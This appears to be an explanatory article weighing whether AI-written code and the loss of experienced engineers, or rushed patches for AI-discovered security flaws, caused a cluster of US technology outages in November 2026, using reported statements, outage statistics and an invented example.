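# Did AI-written code and the loss of experienced engineers cause the November 2026 outages?

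## What failed in November 2026

The November 2026 outages were a series of technology failures, most of them in the United States, that ran from Thursday 12 to Tuesday 17 November. Microsoft's email service went down for almost a day. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, stopped departures nationwide. Payments stalled at large banks, Apple Pay failed, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, had trouble on its classified network. US officials soon ruled out a cyberattack. Two other explanations, both involving artificial intelligence, gained support.

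The patching explanation is that the outages came from hurried fixes for security flaws that AI had found. The replacement explanation is that they came from AI-written code and the loss of experienced engineers. The engineer Tim Allen argued for the replacement explanation in the news outlet Technical.ly, and others have put forward other versions of it. AI-written code means code that a large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) produced wholly or mostly, whether or not a person reviewed it. A company persuaded by the patching explanation would test its fixes for longer, while one persuaded by the replacement explanation would hire engineers back.

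### The six days

Microsoft 365, which includes Outlook email and Teams chat and meetings, failed first. The outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 11:20 a.m. Eastern time on 12 November to 11:10 a.m. the next day, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, as reported in EconoTimes' *Separate U.S. Technology Failures Disrupt Flights, Email and Banking* (2026). People in more than 70 countries lost their email, according to Gioino's *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (2026).

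The number of people affected is less certain. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, wrote that 450 million users could not reach their inboxes. Haranas (2026), in *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026*, reported "hundreds of thousands of users, if not more", including police departments, schools and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The larger figure probably counts everyone with a mailbox on the service, whether or not they tried to use it that day. Haranas also reported that the outage lasted more than 24 hours. Part of that time may have been spent delivering queued mail, since a mail server that cannot deliver a message holds it and tries again later. According to a headline on Fortune's *Outage* page, clearing the backlog would take hours to days.

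A network fault began disrupting the FAA's aircraft communications and radar data at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 13 November, a little over four hours after Microsoft's service came back. The agency ordered a nationwide ground stop, which holds departing aircraft at their airports, "out of an abundance of caution", according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*. The stop lasted more than four hours according to Stoddard (2026), in *Nationwide ground stop lifted, but delays will linger*, and about five according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026).

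The effects lasted much longer than the order. EconoTimes reported an FAA count of 12,462 cancelled flights for 13 November, and CBS News' *Flights expected to return to normal by Sunday night* reported that officials did not expect normal service until Sunday night. The nationwide stop was only the second since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to PBS News' *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to recover* (2026); the other came in January 2023, when a system that sends notices to pilots malfunctioned.

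Two more services failed on the same Friday. Workday sells software that employers use for payroll, timekeeping, leave and benefits. *Workday outage means employees across thousands of businesses can't access accounts* (Phillips, 2026) reports that the outage locked out staff at some 11,500 businesses. *Workday outage disrupts thousands of businesses worldwide* (Hindustan Times, 2026) names Walmart and Target among the company's customers. Employees still had no access at about 9:30 p.m. Eastern time, and it is unclear when service returned.

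Amtrak, the US passenger railway, lost its booking website and app that evening. Calabrese (2026), in *Amtrak booking system experiencing major issues amid nationwide FAA ground stop*, reported the failure at 7:17 p.m. and said that trains were running normally and demand was up. About two hours later, Calabrese's *Amtrak booking system returns to normal after outage* (2026) reported that the system was recovering from what Amtrak called a network outage. Stranded air passengers seeking trains may have added to the load, though Amtrak did not say so.

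Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies, is harder to place in the series. Connectivity problems hit its Northern Virginia data centres at 12:38 UTC (7:38 a.m. Eastern time) on Sunday 15 November and also disrupted sign-ins, according to the status updates collected in outages.live's *AWS* (2026). The end time is not established. AWS had recovered from two other incidents in the preceding nine days or so, one in Oregon that lasted about 2 hours 24 minutes and one in Tokyo that lasted about 5 hours 32 minutes. It is unclear which of these incidents people mean when they count AWS among the November outages. None was large by the year's standards. The AWS entries on Haranas's list for 2026 are drone strikes on data centres in the Middle East and a cooling failure in the eastern United States.

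On Monday 16 November, United Airlines lost several applications that its pilots use, including the one that supplies an aircraft's final weight before departure. Deutscher wrote that the interruption lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a dated list of the failures on a blog about software incidents, quotes an Associated Press headline that gives the duration as 1.5 hours. The shorter figure may cover the applications and the longer one the delays that followed, but neither account makes this clear.

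The same day, JPMorgan Chase customers could not get at their money, and transfers through Zelle, a payment network that many US banks share, arrived late. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) lists outages at Bank of America and Wells Fargo that week too. The three banks' problems may have been connected. Another Associated Press headline in Hochstein's list attributes the delays at other major banks to the problem at Chase, which is plausible because a transfer between banks needs a working system at both. None of these accounts reports how long the banking trouble lasted.

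The last group of outages occurred on Tuesday 17 November. Several Apple services stopped working, including Apple Pay, iCloud and the App Store, and guests had difficulty signing in to the hotel chain Marriott's website and app. The NSA had problems with NSANet, the internal network its staff use to exchange classified information. News reports said that the network "went down", while Hochstein's summary describes only degraded performance. The agency did not disclose how long the problem lasted.

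### Whether the outages need a common cause

The nearest thing to a public count of such failures comes from Downdetector, a website where people report that an app or service has stopped working. It received 6.4 million US reports in the seven days to 17 November, four times a typical week, and 14 million worldwide, three times the usual number. Gioino, who obtained the figures, also breaks them down by company. Microsoft accounts for nearly 3.9 million of the US reports. Without those, about 2.5 million remain, compared with roughly 1.6 million in an ordinary week. Chase drew about 90,000 reports, some 165 times its normal level, and Apple drew about 81,000. Both totals were high for those companies but small compared with Microsoft's.

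Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company Ookla, told Gioino that the timing "looks like a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector calls an outage large when one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. Such outages happen a little more than once a week on average, but that week had four. Only two weeks in the previous year had more, though the 30-day total was typical because October had been quiet. Giles said that outages in Ookla's US and British data have been falling since about 2022, excluding the pandemic years.

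A rough calculation supports Giles. If large outages happened independently at an average rate of 1.2 a week, the chance of four or more in a given week would be about 3 per cent, so a typical year would have one or two such weeks even without a common cause. Counting any seven-day period, rather than fixed calendar weeks, would make such clusters somewhat more frequent.

Downdetector relies on complaints from the public, so it cannot detect a fault on a classified network and measures air traffic failures poorly. It also does not record causes. If the outages fell in the same week by coincidence, they would not need a single explanation, but a rushed patch or a badly written program could still have caused any one of them, so each is worth examining separately.

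### The search for an attacker

Many people suspected sabotage because so many failures happened so close together. The White House said during the ground stop that it had no indication of a "nefarious act". On 17 November the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told reporters "I can tell you 98 percent certainty this isn't a cyberattack" (Tangermann, 2026, *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said the same day that officials had "looked very closely" at the other outages of the past week and had ruled out cyberattacks.

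Officials made these statements before most of the technical investigations had finished, and did not publish their evidence. But the statements are consistent with the organisations' accounts. Microsoft, the FAA, United and Apple each blamed a technical fault, and Hochstein found no report of an attack in any of the nine incidents on the list. Officials also said they had no evidence that the outages were connected.

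### How a change reaches a live system

Several of the organisations traced their outage to a change they had recently made. An invented example shows how a change normally reaches a working system, and how it can do damage even when everyone follows the procedure.

Suppose a county library lets readers renew books on a website that runs on four servers, the computers that answer readers' requests. Each server can handle 100 requests a second, and on a busy day readers send 270 a second in total. Someone discovers that a stranger can open a reader's list of loans. An engineer writes a few lines of code that make the site look up the reader's record before it shows anything. A change like this to software already in use, often made to close a security flaw, is called a patch.

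The patch then goes through several checks:

- **Code review.** Someone other than the author reads the change and approves it before release.
- **Testing.** Automatic tests run on a copy of the website for ten minutes, and the patch passes.
- **Gradual release.** On Monday the library installs the patch on one server and watches for trouble. There is none, so on Tuesday it installs the patch on the other three.

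The website also logs every look-up. The logging program, which somebody wrote years ago, halts the server when the log is full. Nobody noticed because look-ups used to be rare and the log never came near its limit. This is a latent defect, an error that does no harm until particular conditions set it off. The patch creates those conditions by requiring a look-up for every visit, so the log now fills in five days. Neither ten minutes of testing nor one day on a single server could reveal that.

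On Saturday one server happens to be off while a technician replaces its disk, so the other three share the 270 requests, 90 each. Then the server that received the patch first stops. The remaining two now get 135 requests each, more than they can handle, and they stop within seconds. Engineers call this a cascading failure, in which the load from failed servers moves to healthy ones and makes them fail too.

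If all four servers had been running, losing one would have left each of the others handling 90 requests a second. Readers would have noticed nothing, and the staff would have had a day to find the fault before the other logs filled. The missing server is therefore a contributing condition, something that made the failure more likely, larger or longer without starting it. Another is that the person who wrote the logging program left the library in the spring. The remaining staff needed three hours to find a fault that this person might have recognised in minutes.

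They end the outage with a rollback, returning the system to an earlier version that worked. They remove the patch, empty the logs and restart the servers, which brings the website back but also restores the security flaw.

The patch, the old logging program, the disk replacement and the engineer's departure could each partly explain the library's problems that Saturday. The two AI explanations apply at different points. The patching explanation concerns how quickly the fix went through review and testing. AI could have written the patch or the logging program that had been there for years. The loss of engineers could have mattered before the release, if nobody with enough experience reviewed the change, or afterwards, if nobody knew where to look.

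To tell these apart in a real outage, an investigator would need to know who or what wrote the faulty code, how long the change was tested, and who was available when it failed. The investigator would look first for a post-incident report, an organisation's own account of what failed, why, and what it will change. Such reports are scarce for November 2026. Microsoft gave its customers a detailed preliminary report, and an executive posted a shortened version publicly. Hochstein found no public report from Workday, only accounts of what the company had told others, and no technical explanation for United or Marriott.

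## The claim, its versions and its premises

Tim Allen set out the replacement explanation in a guest post, *Yes, all these tech outages are absolutely related* (2026), on 20 November, three days after the last outage. Allen is principal engineer at Wharton Research Data Services, part of the University of Pennsylvania's business school, and helps organise a Python users' group in Philadelphia. Allen has first-hand experience with AI coding tools but does not work for any of the organisations whose systems failed.

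Other writers had made similar arguments during the previous week, and more followed. They agree less than their headlines suggest. Some blame AI-written code, while others think the code was probably fine and that AI caused the damage through its effects on budgets and staffing.

### Allen's argument

Allen writes that the failures at Microsoft, the FAA, Chase, Wells Fargo, Amtrak, Apple and the NSA "are absolutely related", though only indirectly. Allen does not think a cyberattack was responsible, and blames the "hype cycle" around AI, which did harm in three ways:

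- Senior executives believed so much in AI that they made bad decisions.
- Government officials believed in it too, and weakened the country's security.
- Software engineers came to lean on AI tools and lost the practice that kept them sharp.

Allen belongs to the last group, and admits to "rubber stamping code I should have reviewed more thoroughly". The admission is credible because it reflects badly on Allen, and it suggests that even an experienced engineer can start approving changes without fully reading them. We would need Microsoft's and Chase's own review records to establish whether anyone there did the same.

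The point about government needs an extra step, because weak security usually does harm by letting attackers in, and Allen agrees with officials that attackers did not cause these outages. Poor security may instead have left agencies with many flaws to fix in a hurry, in which case this part of the argument would become the patching explanation.

Technical.ly's summary and search description of the post make a stronger claim than Allen's opening. The summary, under the headline, reads "Execs are slashing staff and relying on LLMs to write code", and presents massive system failures as the result. The description supplied to search engines has an expert saying that "replacing veteran developers with LLM-generated code is breaking systems". An executive's bad decision could be almost anything, including a cancelled equipment upgrade, but the description names one decision and makes it the direct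 cause. Editors often write these lines, so the wording may not be Allen's, but it is what people see first in search results.

### Others who blame AI or the loss of staff

On 13 November, while Outlook was still down, Leong (2026) reported in *Microsoft's Historic 365 Outage Nears 24 Hours After Deep Workforce Cuts* that some users wondered whether recent layoffs had played a part. Stevenson (2026), in *Microsoft's Self-Inflicted Outage Follows Plan to Cut Quarter of Workforce*, noted that Microsoft had offered a voluntary buyout to about 60,000 employees, or 27 per cent of its staff, less than three weeks before the outage. That headline overstates the plan, since not everyone who is offered a buyout takes it. Many people who received the offer in late October may also still have been at work on 12 November, so any loss of knowledge that mattered that day more likely came from earlier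 departures.

The blogger Ian Betteridge gave the staffing argument a financial basis in *Ten Blue Links, "have you tried turning Microsoft off and on again?"* (2026). Microsoft had committed $190 billion to capital spending in 2026, largely for AI. Betteridge argues that shareholders expect profits to hold up, so the company has to save elsewhere. Experienced staff are expensive, and in theory AI can make up for their absence, so Microsoft pays them to leave. Their understanding of why its systems work as they do is then lost, because documentation mostly covers what code does. Betteridge thinks Microsoft is "most likely right" that AI-written code did not fail. Each step is plausible, but he does not identify anything that a departed engineer knew and the remaining engineers needed.

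In *Why is Everything Breaking?*, a 1 December piece for a newsletter critical of AI hype, Alex Hanna and Decca Muldowney also doubt that the outages came from AI-written code breaking. They think most people reason that a company puts more AI-written code into its live systems, the code fails, nobody there can repair it, and the service goes down. They allow that this may have happened, but think technical debt is a more likely cause. Technical debt is the extra work left by code and design choices that put speed ahead of soundness, and managers rarely hire people to do that work.

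They argue that a company that adopts AI to produce more code with fewer people adds to this debt. It also loses tacit knowledge, which is what engineers know about a system but have not written down, and leaves too few people to maintain older systems. Those systems can then fail even if they never ran AI-written code. Hanna and Muldowney's example is a case study made with the union of technology workers at the New York Times, where they say management wanted to release products quickly even if review, testing and documentation suffered. The case study is evidence of the pressure they describe, but the newspaper was not among the November failures.

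Breck-McKye (2026) argues in *Software is breaking down at a systemic level* that AI is "both a cause and a symptom" of an older decline. Breck-McKye, a programmer who uses AI heavily at work, dates the trouble to about ten years ago, when two changes spread through the industry. Companies began to rent computing power from firms such as Amazon instead of running their own machines, and programmers began to build on free components written by strangers. These changes saved effort, but they also meant that fewer people understood the details. Employers could then replace specialists with generalists, who had less power to raise the alarm.

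Breck-McKye supports this with other failures from 2026. In October a security firm used AI to find a way to take over websites running on PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. The underlying errors were more than a decade old, so people must have written them. This example supports an argument about long decline better than one about AI-written code. The post also shows the risk of writing early. On 15 November Breck-McKye wrote that a network configuration failure had probably caused Microsoft's outage, but Microsoft later described a bug in its server software.

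Jason Koebler, a journalist at the technology site 404 Media, takes a similar view in *Everything* (2026). Koebler thinks that the failures "are not directly connected" but are symptoms of the same long-running problems in government, society and the technology industry, and that often neither a hack nor AI is explicitly involved. The New York magazine writer John Herrman makes a still broader claim. In a passage that Owen (2026) quotes in *Welcome to the long outage*, Herrman describes systems that could stop working because of a glitch, a hack, sabotage, a clumsy upgrade or an institutional reorganisation. The claim is hard to dispute because it allows so many triggers, but it does little to explain any one outage.

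Two other articles focus mainly on code review. Hindustan Times' *The big Microsoft outage, AI and a comprehension debt* (2026) raised the concern that engineers cannot check the output of AI agents fast enough, or fully understand the systems they are building. The software architect Chris Woodruff developed the point in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (2026). He argues that AI makes changes faster to produce, but developers read code about as fast as they did ten years ago. A team with 40 hours a week for code review and 40 changes to review can spend an hour on each. If AI triples the number of changes, each gets 20 minutes. Woodruff thinks most teams end up approving unread code without ever deciding to.

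Yet Woodruff does not believe this caused the November outages. Woodruff concedes that "you can't point to one outage that was caused by AI-written code" and presents unread code as a future danger. Woodruff also says that people designed, wrote and reviewed all the failed systems "the old way". That claim is too strong, because United and Marriott have not published technical explanations that could confirm it.

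On 16 November, Homeland Security Secretary Mullin suggested that AI systems able to write and change code could be contributing to the outages (Walker, 2026, *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*). Several specialists told Walker they disagreed. Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, called the outages "a decades-old phenomenon" of cascading failures that had nothing to do with AI-written code. Cascading explains how a fault spreads, but not how it starts. A software bug started the failure at Microsoft, and the way the failure spread doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the bug.

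### Four versions of the explanation

These arguments contain four claims, which the invented library website helps to separate. A new patch made one of the site's logs fill faster, and when the log filled up, an old logging program halted the servers.

In the *faulty-code version*, a language model wrote the logging program that contained the defect. In the *unread-code version*, a model wrote the patch and the reviewer approved it without reading it. In the *lost-staff version*, the engineer who knew about the log would have prevented the outage or ended it sooner, but had taken a buyout. In the *neglect version*, the library's managers knew the logging program needed replacing but spent the money on an AI project.

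| Version | What must be true | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty code | A language model wrote the lines that failed, and a competent engineer would probably have avoided the error | A person wrote the lines, they are older than AI coding tools, or the fault was in a cable or a machine |
| Unread code | A model wrote the change, the reviewer barely read it, and careful reading would have revealed the problem | A person wrote the change, or reviewers studied it closely and still missed the problem |
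| Lost staff | People who knew the system had left, AI was the reason, and they would have prevented or shortened the outage | Those people were still there and worked on the repair, or their knowledge would not have helped |
| Neglect | The part that failed was in poor condition because managers had cut its upkeep, and they did so because of AI | Upkeep had not fallen, or the neglect began before companies took up AI |

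Several versions of the claim can be true of the same outage, but evidence for one does not necessarily support another. For example, a company may have lost valuable engineers without using any AI-written code in the system that failed.

The faulty-code version is the closest to Technical.ly's description of Allen's post, and the easiest to test in principle. People write bugs too, so finding one in AI-written code would not show that an outage happened because AI had replaced a programmer. That depends partly on whether AI-written code fails more often than code written by people, for which there is separate evidence. It can also be hard to establish who wrote a particular line, because version records usually name the person who submitted a change, and that person may have had a model write it. The date of the change is more useful, because code from 2010 cannot have come from a large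 language model.

Company denials need careful reading for the same reason. Woodruff reports that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with its outage. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, such as changing settings on a live server. A company could truthfully say that no agent caused a failure even if a programmer had used an AI model to write the faulty code months earlier.

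The unread-code version assumes that reading the code would have helped, which is uncertain. According to Woodruff's summary of Microsoft's initial report, the bug arrived in July in a fix to the gateway servers that stand in front of Microsoft 365. It did no harm for more than three months. Then Teams traffic moved onto a gateway shared with the email service, on a day when nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of use, and US demand reached its daily peak. A reviewer might have spotted the bug by reading the code, but could not have been expected to foresee that combination of events. A defender of this version would need to show that the error was visible in the code itself.

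The unread-code version also has an indirect form, which could be true even if a person wrote the faulty change. If AI-written changes take up most of a team's review time, changes written by people get less attention too. To test this, an investigator would need to know how many changes the reviewers handled and how long they spent on each.

The lost-staff version claims both that the departed engineers would have prevented an outage and that they would have shortened it. Supporting the first claim requires identifying a warning they would have given or a change they would have stopped, while the second can be examined by looking at how the repair team spent its time. There is some evidence on the second claim for Microsoft. *Microsoft Declares "Code Red" After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) describes internal memos, obtained by Reuters, that contain the phrase "fog of war". Engineers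 exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 separate chats, and the data they needed for a diagnosis was spread across several internal tracking systems.

Veterans who knew where to look might have saved hours in those conditions. But a company of Microsoft's size could have scattered its data like this even if all its veterans had stayed. The memos are consistent with the lost-staff version, but they are not much stronger evidence for it than for plain disorganisation. It would help to know who was on those chats, how long they had worked on the service, and whether anyone tried to reach a former colleague.

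The neglect version has the most support among the writers discussed here. David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, gave Walker a general form of it, saying that organisations are cutting out tests, cross-checks and safeguards as they push complex systems to run faster and cheaper. AI's part in this remains doubtful. Hanna and Muldowney note that technical debt is a 35-year-old concept, and the decline Breck-McKye describes began well before chatbots. Mark Giles of Ookla, the company behind Downdetector, told Gioino of a cycle in banking over the past three or four years. A bank introduces something new and spends less on resilience, outages gradually increase, customers complain, and the bank invests in resilience again. Giles did not say that this had happened at Chase, but the cycle shows how neglect can come and go without AI. The replacement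 explanation is right only if AI made neglect worse, for example by diverting money from maintenance.

### Whether anyone could prove or refute it

Hanna and Muldowney think the public is unlikely ever to learn whether AI-written code failed. Private companies have reason to keep quiet because they want to defend their investments in AI and do not want to rehire the people they laid off. Nick Heer, who writes the technology blog Pixel Envy, criticised journalists in *The Microsoft Outage Is a Warning for the World* (13 November 2026) for speculating about layoffs and AI-based development while the service was still down. But Heer also wrote that it would be difficult to trust a Microsoft report that entirely ruled AI out, because Microsoft sells AI tools for writing software.

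The suspicion is reasonable, but it can make the explanation impossible to refute if an admission is taken as confirmation, and silence or denial as what a guilty company would offer. A denial from an interested party is weak evidence, but it should still lower confidence in the explanation a little. A detailed report deserves more weight than a bare denial because engineers inside and outside the company can check whether its details are consistent. Microsoft produced a detailed preliminary report, which is more than Hanna and Muldowney expected of private firms.

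Public bodies are easier to press for answers. Hanna and Muldowney want Congress to investigate the FAA's failures. An inquiry with access to maintenance budgets, staff lists and the history of each change could test all four versions of the claim for at least one of the outages.

### Whether the outages share a cause

Allen's claim that the outages are "related" adds another premise, that they share a cause. A single event might have broken several services, as the trouble at Chase seems to have delayed transfers at other banks, or a background change might have made failures more likely everywhere. Allen's claim that AI hype relates the outages indirectly is about a background change.

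There is little sign that a single event caused all the outages. WDIY's *What's going on with all the tech outages?* (2026), from a public radio station in Pennsylvania, reported no evidence that they were connected or coordinated. The stated triggers also differ. Chase blamed an internal software bug, Apple a faulty internal update, and the FAA described a flood of network traffic that made old equipment unstable. "There's very little that these incidents have in common, actually," Fong-Jones told Walker.

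A background change is harder to rule out, but the main argument for one is weaker than it sounds. It holds that so many failures in six days cannot be chance. Suppose that headline-making outages happen independently at an average rate of two a week. The chance of six or more in a week chosen in advance is about 1.7 per cent. But people noticed this week because it was bad, and they would have noticed any other bad week. Each week has a 98.3 per cent chance of five or fewer outages, so the chance that all 52 weeks of a year do is about 42 per cent. That leaves a 58 per cent chance that unrelated outages produce at least one week with six or more.

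At Downdetector's usual rate of large outages, chance alone would produce one or two weeks a year like November's. The two busier weeks of the past year, one in June and one at Christmas, are harder to explain by chance, because weeks with five or more large outages should come less than once every two years at that rate. Outages therefore seem to cluster somewhat more than they would by chance. One ordinary reason may be that many companies face unusual demand at the same time, as they do at Christmas. Bad weeks were already occurring before November.

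A cluster of outages looks even larger when people are paying attention to it. Koebler points out that during a run of outages people connect new ones to the story, including some they would normally ignore, and gives the example of a cyberattack on the International Ice Hockey Federation. The security technologist Bruce Schneier told Walker that people "generally interpret coincidences as conspiracies".

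Downdetector flagged problems at 67 US services on Tuesday 17 November, the most on any day of the year, compared with 16 on a typical day. These may not have been 67 separate faults, because a failure in one widely used service can register as trouble at many others. Koebler tried to rent a bicycle that afternoon and then to pay in the Uber app, and suspected the bicycle and the phone service before learning that Apple Pay was down. Someone in that position might well report a problem with Uber.

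If AI had recently made outages much more frequent, the effect should last longer than a week. Luke Kehoe, an analyst at Ookla, told Walker that there had been three major outages in the 30 days to 16 November, fewer than the typical five. If AI had doubled the underlying rate to ten a month, the chance of seeing exactly three would be less than 1 per cent, compared with about 14 per cent at the ordinary rate. Including Apple's failure the next day would bring the count to four and barely change the conclusion. A sudden doubling is therefore unlikely, although one month is far too short to detect a smaller rise, such as a fifth.

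This comparison could miss harm done by AI. Programmers were already using AI heavily throughout the past year, so the "typical" figure may already include that harm, and only a longer record could show whether it does. The decline that Ookla has recorded since about 2022 is evidence against the replacement explanation, because AI coding tools spread during those years. In the autumn of 2025, after failures at Amazon Web Services, Microsoft's cloud service Azure and the web security firm Cloudflare, experts quoted in The Week's *Blackouts* also said that outages were not becoming more numerous. They blamed consolidation. More websites now depend on a few large companies, so a minor fault at one of them does wider damage. Consolidation is also a background change, but it does not require any AI-written code.

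Another count, however, shows a rise. Woodruff cites a tracker that lists 63 significant outages since 2020 at Cloudflare and the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, 19 of them in 2026. The previous six years averaged just over seven a year, so the rate has more than doubled. Part of the rise may come from better record-keeping, since recent incidents are easier to find than those of 2020, and some of this year's cloud failures had physical causes, such as the drone strikes on Amazon's data centres. But the tracker covers companies that other businesses depend on, and Woodruff reports that changes people had made set off the vast majority of the outages it lists. Both AI explanations predict more failures of that kind.

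## The rival explanation: hurried patches for flaws found by AI

According to the patching explanation, AI found old errors faster than people could safely repair them, whether or not it had also written faulty code. Cabinet members, a senior senator and the heads of large technology companies all proposed some form of this explanation within about a week of the first failure, so it has had a much easier reception than the replacement explanation. Whether it deserves that reception depends on what changed in each system before it failed, and why, which is the same kind of evidence needed to judge the replacement explanation.

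### How a discovered flaw could lead to an outage

AI models can find mistakes in existing code, such as the PHP flaws that came to light in October. The security startup Calif also used AI to help find a bug in Java, a programming language that many large companies depend on, and US authorities urged organisations on 17 November to install the fix (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). That warning came too late to explain most of the outages, but it was at least the second such alert in two months.

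An attacker with a similar model can find the same mistake. The security researcher Brendan Dolan-Gavitt said that obscurity used to protect a flaw for years or decades, and "now it buys you days". *Here's a theory for why everything is breaking down* (Lee, 2026) quotes him and describes an FBI warning about ARTEX, a system that combines several AI models to break into networks. Intruders using ARTEX had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours.

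Releasing a patch can make anyone who has not yet installed it easier to attack, because comparing the old and new versions of the program reveals roughly where the flaw was. As Grantham-Philips and colleagues note, Google reported in November that attackers were using language models to work backwards from patches in this way.

Organisations respond by installing more patches and installing them sooner. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told a New York Times conference that a patch must now go straight from release into live systems, because attackers are already using the flaw. "That's going to create instability," he said.

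Testing has to fit into the same schedule. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, said in The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without a full round of tests. These patches often change parts that many programs share, such as the kernel at the centre of an operating system, so a mistake can stop programs that the patch's author never considered. Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects.

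A sound patch can cause an outage too. Many patches take effect only after a restart, and a server that has run for years may fail to start again because of an earlier, unrelated change that nobody noticed. An organisation may also install so many patches at once that the work overloads its systems. Testing each patch for longer might not prevent either problem.

Haste can explain an outage only if the skipped step would have found the fault. At the invented library, the engineer tried the patch on one server for a day before installing it on the rest. Skipping that test would have been careless, but it would not have caused the outage, because the log took five days to fill.

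### How many flaws, and how many patches

Most public counts of software flaws use Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue that gives each confirmed flaw a number. The catalogue grew by about 100,000 entries between January and mid-November 2026. Lee reports that this is more than it grew in 2024 and 2025 combined, and that more than half of the new flaws are rated severe or critical. The count includes flaws that people found without AI, so it overstates AI's direct contribution.

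Attackers are known to have used 1,363 of the 100,000 flaws, or about 1.4 per cent, according to figures from Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, published in The Straits Times. With so few used, this much hurry may not have been necessary. If a company could tell which flaws attackers would use, it could rush a few patches and test the others properly. Bressers makes a similar point about setting priorities. But nobody can be certain in advance which flaws are dangerous, some attacks go undetected, and the share may be low partly because companies patched quickly.

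News reports cite two different monthly totals for Microsoft, sometimes as though they were the same figure.

| Month | Flaws Microsoft fixed | Same month in 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2026 | About 1,400 | About 170 | About 8 times |
| November 2026 | More than 1,200 | Slightly over 60, calculated from the increase | Nearly 20 times |

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) takes the October figures from the Wall Street Journal, and The Straits Times takes the November ones from the security firm Qualys. The Journal and Qualys may not have counted in exactly the same way. November's increase looks larger because Microsoft fixed few flaws in November 2025; it fixed fewer in November 2026 than in October. Over the two months together, it fixed about 11 times as many as in the same months a year earlier.

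Microsoft bundles many fixes into one update, so an administrator does not install 1,400 separate patches. However, a larger bundle changes more code and is harder to test. The totals also mainly measure work for organisations that run Microsoft's software, so they are poor evidence about why Microsoft's own email service failed.

The timing of the patches is also a problem for this explanation. If the volume of patches drove outages, October should have been at least as bad as November, yet Downdetector recorded a quiet October. October's patches may not have reached live systems until November, because large organisations can take weeks to install updates, but patches that waited that long were probably less rushed than the explanation requires.

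Bank of America provides more direct evidence of the pressure. In October it disclosed that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on patching flaws exposed by Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Forlini takes these numbers from CNBC. The bank gave them a month before its November trouble, when it had no outage to excuse. They show that the work was heavy and expensive, but not that any of it went wrong.

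### Who blamed patches, and how they would know

Several news reports rely on one article in the Washington Sun. It reported that bank executives and the NSA had privately told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI caused that week's outages. According to Stanciuc, three unnamed people familiar with the talks described them to the reporter Jeff Stein. They said the fixes had temporarily overwhelmed the systems. A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through a lot of patches at once, "more than the system was designed for" (quoted in Tangermann).

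This account is worth taking seriously because bank executives and NSA officials are well placed to know what caused the outages. But it reached the public third-hand, and Stanciuc's summary does not identify the executives or any particular patch. Some later coverage omitted these caveats. In Tangermann's headline, the banks and the NSA "admit" that AI was responsible, although their public statements differ from what they reportedly said in private. The NSA publicly mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance", and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug.

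Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly supported this explanation. On 17 November he said that AI was putting enormous pressure on companies and agencies to patch at once, and that "the evidence so far points toward legitimate efforts to secure our systems" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). He also said that investigators still needed to determine what had happened. *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (IANS, 2026) notes that he named no affected system and gave no technical findings.

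A spokesperson for Warner's team was more definite, telling Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA outage and to the "banking outages". This may not be independent support for the Washington Sun, because Warner's office may have learned of the link in the same private talks. Warner also has legislation to promote, and the outages help his case, though that does not make him wrong. He was already sponsoring a bill on AI safety testing and incident reporting, and *Sen. Mark Warner doesn't believe rogue AI or a foreign actors are* (Walsh, 2026) reports that he wants to require companies to disclose AI vulnerabilities.

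Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, made the most specific claim. In television interviews on 17 November, Clayton said that patching after the October PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up" as expected, and that this had happened at the NSA. *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages* (Price and Claman, 2026) covers one of the interviews. Clayton oversees the US intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and so had good access to the facts there, but less insight into the computers of a bank or an airline.

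Clayton's sworn testimony to a House committee the next day was broader. He called the incidents "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes", Gooding (2026) reports in *Trump admin defends response to tech, FAA outages at House hearing*. "Technical changes" could include a new router or an upgrade with no security purpose. In his CNBC interview, he had also spoken of patches and upgrades as though they were one activity. The distinction matters for the patching explanation because flaws found by AI create pressure for security patches, not for every upgrade.

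Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin gave some support to both explanations. The day after he suggested AI that can write code might be contributing, he told reporters that "new technology" was going on top of "really old computer systems" and overwhelming them, according to Tangermann. At the House hearing on 18 November, he said the outages were unrelated. *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reports that he also promised to ask companies for more information about big patches before they take effect. The promise makes sense if Mullin thought patches were a danger, but his earlier remarks don't settle which explanation is right.

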